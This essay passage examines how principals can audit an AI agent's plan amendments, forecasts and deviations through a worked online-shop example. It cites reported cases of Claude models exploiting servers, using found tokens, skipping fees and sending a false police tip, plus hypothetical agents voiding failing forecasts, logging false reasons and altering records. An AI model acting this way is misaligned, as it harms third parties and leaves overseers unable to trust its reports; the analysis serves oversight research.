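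Rubin then imagines the researcher repeating the study many times. Some samples would lead to one test and some to the other, and further surprises would lead to further changes. As with the biomedical researcher's five health outcomes, each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The error rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many tests the surprises would lead to. By this reasoning, it can't be calculated for a study that followed its plan exactly either, if the researcher would have changed the plan had the data looked different.

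Researchers who never deviate from their plan still face the problem, because their test will be invalid for some samples. Rubin thinks fixed plans work best where people already understand the conditions well, as in industrial quality control. He also warns that filing a plan can make researchers unconsciously reluctant to consider criticism of it. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), Devezer, Navarro and colleagues agree that strict adherence can lock researchers into a faulty plan, and conclude that preregistration cannot ensure statistical rigour.

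*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) defends preregistration as a way to make tests severe and as one of the social arrangements that let other people audit a claim. But Mayo does not think every claim has to come before the data. For example, if police search a whole DNA database and find one match, and the test almost never gives a false match, they have good evidence against that person even though they suspected nobody beforehand.

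Her argument applies well to the reasons an agent gives for changing its plan. Suppose the agent searches the returns log and finds that 70 of the 77 returned parcels had split along the same seam. It didn't predict this, but so many identical splits would be very unlikely if the packaging were sound. The principal can accept faulty packaging as the explanation on that evidence and still count the original returns forecast as a miss.

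Rubin's objection matters more for an agent's forecasting record than for its actions. The principal mainly wants to know what the agent did and whether it was sensible, which doesn't require an error rate. But an agent that may redefine or withdraw its forecasts has an unknown number of chances to look accurate, even if it makes every change in good faith. A principal can limit this by keeping a score for the original forecasts, regardless of later changes.

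A blog post, *Preregistration is a floor not a ceiling* (2024), offers a simpler rule, which is that researchers should do everything in the plan and then anything else that seems worthwhile. An agent can follow this rule in its reports by giving the return rate as first defined before adding other measures. The rule doesn't work for most actions, because an agent can't both cut a price and leave it unchanged.

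### What an amendment should record

An amendment lets the agent change course and leaves the principal with something to check. For the price cut, it might read as follows.

> **Amendment 1:** day 10, 14:20 UTC
>
> **Original plan:** Cut the best-seller's price by 10%, from $15.00 to $13.50, from day 15.
>
> **New plan:** Keep the price at $15.00 for the rest of the month.
>
> **Known at this time:** The manufacturer raised the unit cost from $12 to $14 in its day 9 invoice. The shop has taken 325 orders.
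>
> **Reason:** At the reduced price, the shop would lose $0.50 on each sale.
>
> **Original forecast:** 80% chance of more than 1,000 orders, given the price cut.
>
> **New forecast:** 60% chance of more than 1,000 orders, without the price cut.
>
> **Other forecasts affected:** None.

The software that stores the record should timestamp each amendment so that the agent can't backdate it. The original wording stays in the record, so the principal can see what changed without comparing two documents.

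The line about what the agent knew is the easiest to leave out, but it is important for judging the change. When psychologists report deviations, they use templates to state whether the researcher had already seen the data, or even the results, since a change made afterwards is more open to bias. The shop had 325 orders by the afternoon of day 10, a rate of just over 1,000 a month, so the principal can see that the agent wasn't abandoning a forecast that was already certain to fail.

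Once the outcome is known, the agent can explain a forecast but should not amend it. If the agent predicted returns of "under 5%" and they stand at 7% on day 30, changing the forecast to "under 8%" would falsely suggest that the agent had foreseen the result.

Agents also have to make decisions that the plan left open, such as how many packaging firms to ask for a quote. These aren't deviations, because the agent never said what it would do, but it should still list the important ones separately. If the plan leaves the same decision open every month, the principal can ask the agent to include it in the next one.

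### Which changes need approval

The principal should settle on day 1 which changes the agent may log without asking. If the agent had to ask about every change, the principal would soon be approving requests without reading them. But the principal's approval on day 1 would mean little if the agent could change anything without asking. The table shows how the principal might sort the changes in the shop.

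| Change | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ask two more packaging firms for quotes | Logs it | The aim and the limits stay the same |
| Cancel the price cut, which nobody else is relying on | Logs it | The agent can easily reverse the decision |
| Cancel the price cut after the owner has bought stock for it | Asks first | The owner has already acted on the plan |
| Spend $2,300 on advertising | Asks first | The principal set the limit at $2,000 |
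| Run a 30% clearance sale instead of the 10% cut | Asks first | The new action has risks the principal hasn't considered |
| Drop both the price cut and the change of supplier | Requests an early check-in | Almost nothing is left of the approved plan |
| Continue after several customers report injuries from the packaging | Stops sending it and requests an early check-in | The principal approved the plan without knowing of this danger |

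An amendment can't raise a spending limit by itself. If the agent had logged "advertising limit now $2,300" and carried on, the record would be accurate but the agent would still have broken the limit.

The rules also need to cover what the agent does if the principal doesn't reply. The safest default is usually the course that is easier to undo. The agent would leave the price alone and stop advertising at $2,000, even if it lost a few sales.

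An agent could also avoid an early check-in by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose a plan has four actions and the agent replaces one each week. Each amendment has a plan distance of only 2, but after four weeks the distance from the original plan is 8 and none of the approved actions remain. The principal should measure each new version against the original plan as well as the version before it.

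### Scoring a forecast after the plan changes

The shop took 1,100 orders, so the event described in both versions of the orders forecast happened. The principal could treat the cancelled price cut in three ways.

| Treatment | Brier score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Void the forecast | None | Nothing about orders, because the condition was not met |
| Score only the original 80% | 0.04 | How reliable the day 1 figure was as a guide to the month |
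| Score the original 80% and the revised 60% | 0.04 and 0.16 | The same, and whether the revision improved the forecast |

Voiding the forecast (withdrawing it without a score) is strictly correct. But the owner may have ordered stock based on the 80% figure without thinking much about the condition attached to it. Scoring the original forecast shows how useful that figure was to the owner, even though it no longer tests what the agent said.

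The revised forecast scored worse than the original this month, but it may still have been the better forecast. If the true chance of more than 1,000 orders was 60% once the agent had cancelled the cut, a forecast of 60% had an expected score of 0.24, which is better than the 0.28 expected for a forecast of 80%. A principal would need many pairs of original and revised forecasts to find out whether an agent's revisions usually help.

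The two scores also belong in separate columns. Averaging them to 0.10 would count one month's orders twice and let the agent easily improve its record. It could revise its forecast to 99% on day 29, with 1,050 orders already dispatched, and get an almost perfect score. Revisions are comparable only with other forecasts made about as long before the result.

Scoring the original forecast gives the agent a reason to be careful on day 1, and scoring the final version as well gives it a reason to keep the forecast up to date. This works only if both scores are kept when the plan changes.

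### The danger of voiding forecasts

Suppose an agent makes ten forecasts of 80%, and six come true. The agent is overconfident, and its mean Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than if it had said 50% every time. Now suppose it is allowed to void three of the four forecasts that failed. Six of the remaining seven came true, or 86%, so the agent looks well calibrated or even slightly cautious, and its mean Brier score falls to 0.13.

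The agent doesn't have to falsify anything to do this. It only has to cancel the planned actions that its failing forecasts depend on.

If an agent had picked three of the ten forecasts at random, all three would have been failures only one time in 30. That is a reason to look at the amendments, but a cancelled plan and a failed forecast can share an innocent cause. For example, a rise in costs can lead an agent to drop a promotion and also reduce the shop's sales.

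The principal can make voiding less useful by allowing it only when a condition written on day 1 has failed, and by reporting the number of voided forecasts next to the score. If the outcomes can still be observed, the principal can also calculate the score with the voided forecasts included. The agent above would have two scores, 0.13 and 0.28, and the difference would show how much its record depended on the forecasts it voided.

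It is better still to ask on day 1 for a forecast that applies whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent sees an 80% chance of more than 1,000 orders with the price cut, a 60% chance without it, and a 90% chance that it will make the cut. Its overall forecast should then be:

**0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%**

This forecast can be scored without a price cut, and with 1,100 orders its Brier score is 0.05. The 90% forecast that the cut would go ahead scores 0.81, because the agent didn't foresee its own change of plan. One such miss is unremarkable, but if it happens every month, the principal should stop ordering stock based on the agent's plans.

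### Plans that need fewer amendments

An agent can avoid some amendments by putting conditions in the original plan, as in Vaccaro's staged plans for experiments. On day 1 it might write: "Cut the best-seller's price by 10% from day 15, unless the manufacturer's latest invoice puts the unit cost above $13." The principal can check this line almost as easily as one without the condition, because the check requires only the invoice and the shop's price history.

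But each condition makes the whole plan harder to check. Five independent yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations. Few owners would read 32 plans, and almost anything the agent did would match one of them. If the agent made forecasts for every combination, the owner could score only those for the combination that occurred. A vague condition is worse, because "unless the market weakens" would let the agent cancel the cut in almost any month.

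Conditions also cover only events that someone anticipated. Saetti and Scala note that when the number of unexpected situations has no limit, an agent needs a way to replan as it goes. A plan with conditions for costs, stock and delivery times would still need an amendment if a competitor copied the product.

The other option is to fix aims and limits and leave the steps to the agent. The shop's plan might be to make at least $3,000 in profit, spend at most $2,000 on advertising, offer no discount above 15% and keep every product on sale. The agent could then try a price cut, drop it and offer free delivery instead, all without amending the plan. This option also avoids committing the agent to poor steps, since following them can leave it worse off than having no plan.

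A program can check these limits every day, and a forecast of the month's profit doesn't depend on any particular step. But the owner can no longer check for most deviations from the plan, because the agent never named its steps. The owner also can't object on day 1 to an unwise action that is within the limits, such as moving all the packaging to an untested supplier. If returns then rise, the owner has to work out from the logs what the agent changed and why.

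The best choice can differ from one line of the plan to the next. Rubin's point about quality control suggests fixing the parts of the work that everyone understands, such as spending limits and refund deadlines. Named steps suit actions that other people will rely on or that are hard to undo, such as the change of supplier. The price cut had one obvious risk, so one condition about costs would have covered it. Under such a plan, the agent would not have needed an amendment on day 10, but it would still have had to ask before spending the last $300.

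## What can a reviewer conclude from a deviation?

An agent can follow its plan or depart from it, and the result can match the forecast or miss it. All four combinations occurred during the shop's month.

| Part of the month | Did the agent follow the plan? | Was the result as forecast? | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier change | Yes | Yes | Did the new packaging do what the owner wanted? |
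| Returns | Yes | No | Did returns rise after the packaging changed? |
| Orders | No | Yes | Was it sensible to cancel the price cut, given what the agent knew on day 10? |
| Advertising | No | No | When did the agent know it had passed $2,000, and what did it do then? |

A deviation may mean that the agent was unlucky, misjudged how customers behave, faced conditions that changed after it stated its plan, could not do what it promised, or disregarded its instructions. Bad luck needs no response, but an agent that disregards instructions probably needs fewer permissions.

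### What the shop's results suggest

The agent forecast a 70% chance of completing the supplier change by day 15 and completed it on day 12. Good negotiating or a quick supplier could explain the early finish, but so could paying too much or not testing the boxes. This line of the comparison would look the same in each case.

The agent kept to the part of its plan that affected returns, but customers still returned 77 of 1,100 orders. Whether bad luck can explain this depends on the shop's usual return rate. If that rate is 5%, the chance of 77 or more returns is well below 1%. If it is 6%, the chance is about 9%, and the main fault may lie in the forecast, which gave a 90% chance to a better-than-usual month.

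The packaging changed on day 12, so the owner can investigate it separately. Suppose customers returned 20 of the 400 orders sent in the old boxes (5%) and 57 of the 700 sent in the new ones (8%). The higher rate would suggest that the new boxes caused the problem with returns, even though the supplier change went exactly to plan.

A rise in costs explains why the agent cancelled the price cut, but not why the shop still took 1,100 orders. Demand may have been unusually strong, or the agent may have overestimated how much the discount would matter to customers when it planned the cut. Sales from similar months at full price would help a reviewer tell which explanation is right.

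The extra $300 on the advertising bill has several possible explanations. The platform may have reported spending a day late, so the agent could not stop in time. The agent may have thought the $2,000 limit excluded a 15% sales tax, which would bring the bill to exactly $2,300. Or it may have seen the total pass $2,000 and carried on because sales were good. The log can help distinguish between these explanations, since it shows what information the agent had before each purchase.

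Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of its task. Clearer information might help with the first problem but wouldn't be enough to fix the second.

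### How much one unexplained deviation means

A principal may worry that a deviation means the agent has departed from its mandate, the goals and limits the principal set. Bayes' rule shows how much more worried the principal should be after one deviation.

Suppose an agent departs from its mandate in 2% of months. An unexplained deviation from the plan appears in 90% of those months and in 30% of the others, when the agent has merely adapted to events or forgotten a step. Then:

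**Chance of a departure, given an unexplained deviation = (0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6%**

In 1,000 such months, the principal would see an unexplained deviation in 312, and only 18 of those would involve a departure from the mandate. A principal who dismissed the agent after any unexplained deviation, assuming it had departed from the mandate, would be mistaken 94% of the time.

Now suppose the agent records its legitimate changes as amendments, so that an unexplained deviation appears in only 3% of ordinary months. The principal would see about 47 months with one, and 18 of them would still involve a departure, so the chance that such a month involves a departure rises to about 38%. The agent behaves no worse than before, but its unlogged changes are more informative because it logs the harmless ones.

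Even with a 38% probability that the agent disregarded its instructions, the deviation is more likely to be innocent. That probability is a good reason to read the log or pause the agent's spending, but it isn't high enough to conclude that the agent disregarded them.

The 2% is a guess, and the true figure depends heavily on the agent and its job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This rate can't be applied to a shop, because AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and the test ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general release models.

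The table shows how the answer changes with that rate and with how often ordinary deviations occur. It includes 75% because agents in the experiments by Oota and colleagues broke their plans in a third to almost nine tenths of runs.

| Months in which the agent departs from its mandate | Unexplained deviations in 75% of other months | In 30% | In 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 6% | 38% |
| 21% | 24% | 44% | 89% |

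An agent could also hide a departure by logging a false reason for it. If it did this for half of the departures that would otherwise have shown up as unexplained deviations, the 38% would fall to 23%. The chance that a month without unexplained deviations included a departure would rise from 0.2% to 1.1%. The principal should therefore check some of the logged reasons too. For the cancelled price cut, that means looking at the manufacturer's invoice from day 9.

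### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. The agent had good reason to cancel the price cut, because the shop would have lost $0.50 on each sale at the lower price. The reason would have been just as good if orders had then fallen to 700, but the owner might have blamed the agent.

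An owner can also judge forecasts too harshly. A perfectly calibrated agent that files four independent forecasts of 90% each month will miss at least one of them in 34% of months. An owner who punished every miss would do so about five times a year, and would teach the agent to forecast only what is certain.

Outcome bias leads reviewers to excuse a bad decision that happens to turn out well. Suppose the agent skips a packaging check, creating a 10% chance each month that a customer is hurt. An owner who objects only after an injury will accept the shortcut in nine months out of ten. If the agent keeps skipping the check, the chance of an injury within a year is about 72%.

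The forum post *Claude’s malicious compliance and normalization of deviance* describes how the manufacturer Thiokol and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed about how much failure a space shuttle seal could withstand, but agreed to go ahead anyway. The post's author considers that decision defensible by itself, but thinks it made similar compromises more likely later. The author sees a parallel in language models, though the evidence is only anecdotal and comes from coding with Claude. Still, an owner who says nothing about an unlogged deviation because sales were good has set a similar precedent.

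Replacing the owner with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, lists "fallacy oversight" among their biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) defines this as ignoring logical errors in the reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct. It also cites research showing that model judges favour longer answers more than people do, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and models. These findings come from judging answers rather than an agent's month of work, but they are a reason to keep explanations of deviations short and to check any document the explanations cite.

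The reviewer can reduce outcome bias by judging the agent's conduct before looking at the results. The owner would read the plan, the amendments and the relevant parts of the log, and write down which departures were reasonable before opening the sales figures. If the reviewer is a language model, the owner can also test for the bias by giving it the same log twice, once with good results attached and once with bad ones. If the model assesses the agent's conduct differently the second time, the results have influenced its assessment.

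### What a clean score leaves out

An agent can follow its plan and forecast correctly while doing harm. Suppose its owner tells it to reduce the cost of refunds, meaning that fewer products should arrive broken. The agent plans to reject every claim made more than seven days after delivery, gives a 95% chance that refunds will stay under $500, and is right. Its Brier score is 0.0025, which is almost perfect, but customers with valid claims have lost their money.

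The instruction can also be the mistake. If the owner had asked for the seven-day rule without knowing that customers were legally entitled to longer, the agent could have followed the instruction exactly and correctly forecast how many claims it would reject.

Effects that nobody asked about don't enter the score either. In *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, Sharma (2026) describes a man who asked OpenClaw, an agent running on Claude, to book him a place in a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist without being asked. A forecast that the man would get a place could have scored well despite this, and few people would think to ask for a forecast of how many other people would lose their places.

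An agent that writes the record of results can make the record match its forecast. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog include agents altering records and mislabelling a transcript. A shop agent that controls the returns log could enter some returned parcels as exchanges and report a return rate of 4%. The principal would have to compare the log with the courier's records to detect the false entries.

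Even an honest record is useful only if someone searches it well. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of its models' actions. The scan relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found those transcripts only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then ran a broader scan of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million that an earlier stage had flagged. Anthropic reports that this scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

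The owner can catch some misunderstandings by reading the forecasts before approving the plan. A forecast of "refunds under $500" fits both what the owner meant and what the agent intended. But if the agent also had to forecast complaints and gave an 80% chance that they would double, the owner would have good reason to ask how it meant to save the money.

An owner can catch a misunderstanding from the agent's forecasts only if the misunderstanding changes at least one forecast, and the agent foresees that effect and states it honestly. The owner also has to notice that the figure is wrong for the intended goal. An owner who believed that most late claims were fraudulent might see a forecast of 60 rejected claims as good news.

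### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites and servers that the company had not intended. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the earlier security incidents. They can be used to test what a reviewer could have caught if each model had filed a plan before starting work.

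Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In two other cases, Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens it had found, first to send requests directly to the server behind a local government's property map, and in the other case to query a state agency's database without paying the fee.

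Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that another model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Claude also used URL shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Few or none of these actions would have counted as deviations from a plan that stated only the task, such as "complete the analysis" or "get the property data". More would have counted if the plan had also specified methods and limits.

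| What Claude did | Line in a plan that would have made it a deviation |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on a university server | Use only the university's public tool |
| Sent requests directly to the property map's server | Get the data through the public map |
| Queried a state database without paying | Pay any fee before using the data |
| Submitted forms to a government website | Fill in the forms but stop before submission |
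| Used URL shorteners | Keep within the fetch tool's limits |
| Sent an invented tip to the police | Do not submit forms on real websites |

Anthropic describes most of the behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. One general line, "if access is blocked or restricted, stop and report it", would therefore have covered the server, the tokens, the unpaid fee and the URL shorteners. Nobody could be expected to think of a separate line for each in advance. The general line would also have given the model an instruction to follow when its original plan failed.

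A forecast might have helped with the fee. If the model had predicted the cost of the data, a bill of zero would have been a forecast error in its favour. An owner who investigates only bad surprises would have missed that error.

A false police tip sent by Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been harder to catch by comparing the model's actions with a plan. The model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", one of which was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Its instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not submitting forms in general. A plan based on those instructions would have had the same gap, so sending the tip would have counted as following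 the plan.

The model also couldn't have listed the tip at the start, because it hadn't yet seen which pages it would get. A forecast might still have exposed the problem. If Anthropic had asked for the chance that a real organisation would receive a made-up message, any answer well above zero would have been a reason to rewrite the instructions. But the model might have answered 0%. Anthropic believes the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone, and if it didn't consider how the message would affect real people, it couldn't have warned Anthropic about that.

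Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, not by comparing actions with earlier statements. The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch. A daily check for submitted forms could have found it much sooner.

Such a check might also have flagged many harmless runs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the chance that a deviation from one of these plans would have meant a real problem, which could be 6%, 38% or something else.
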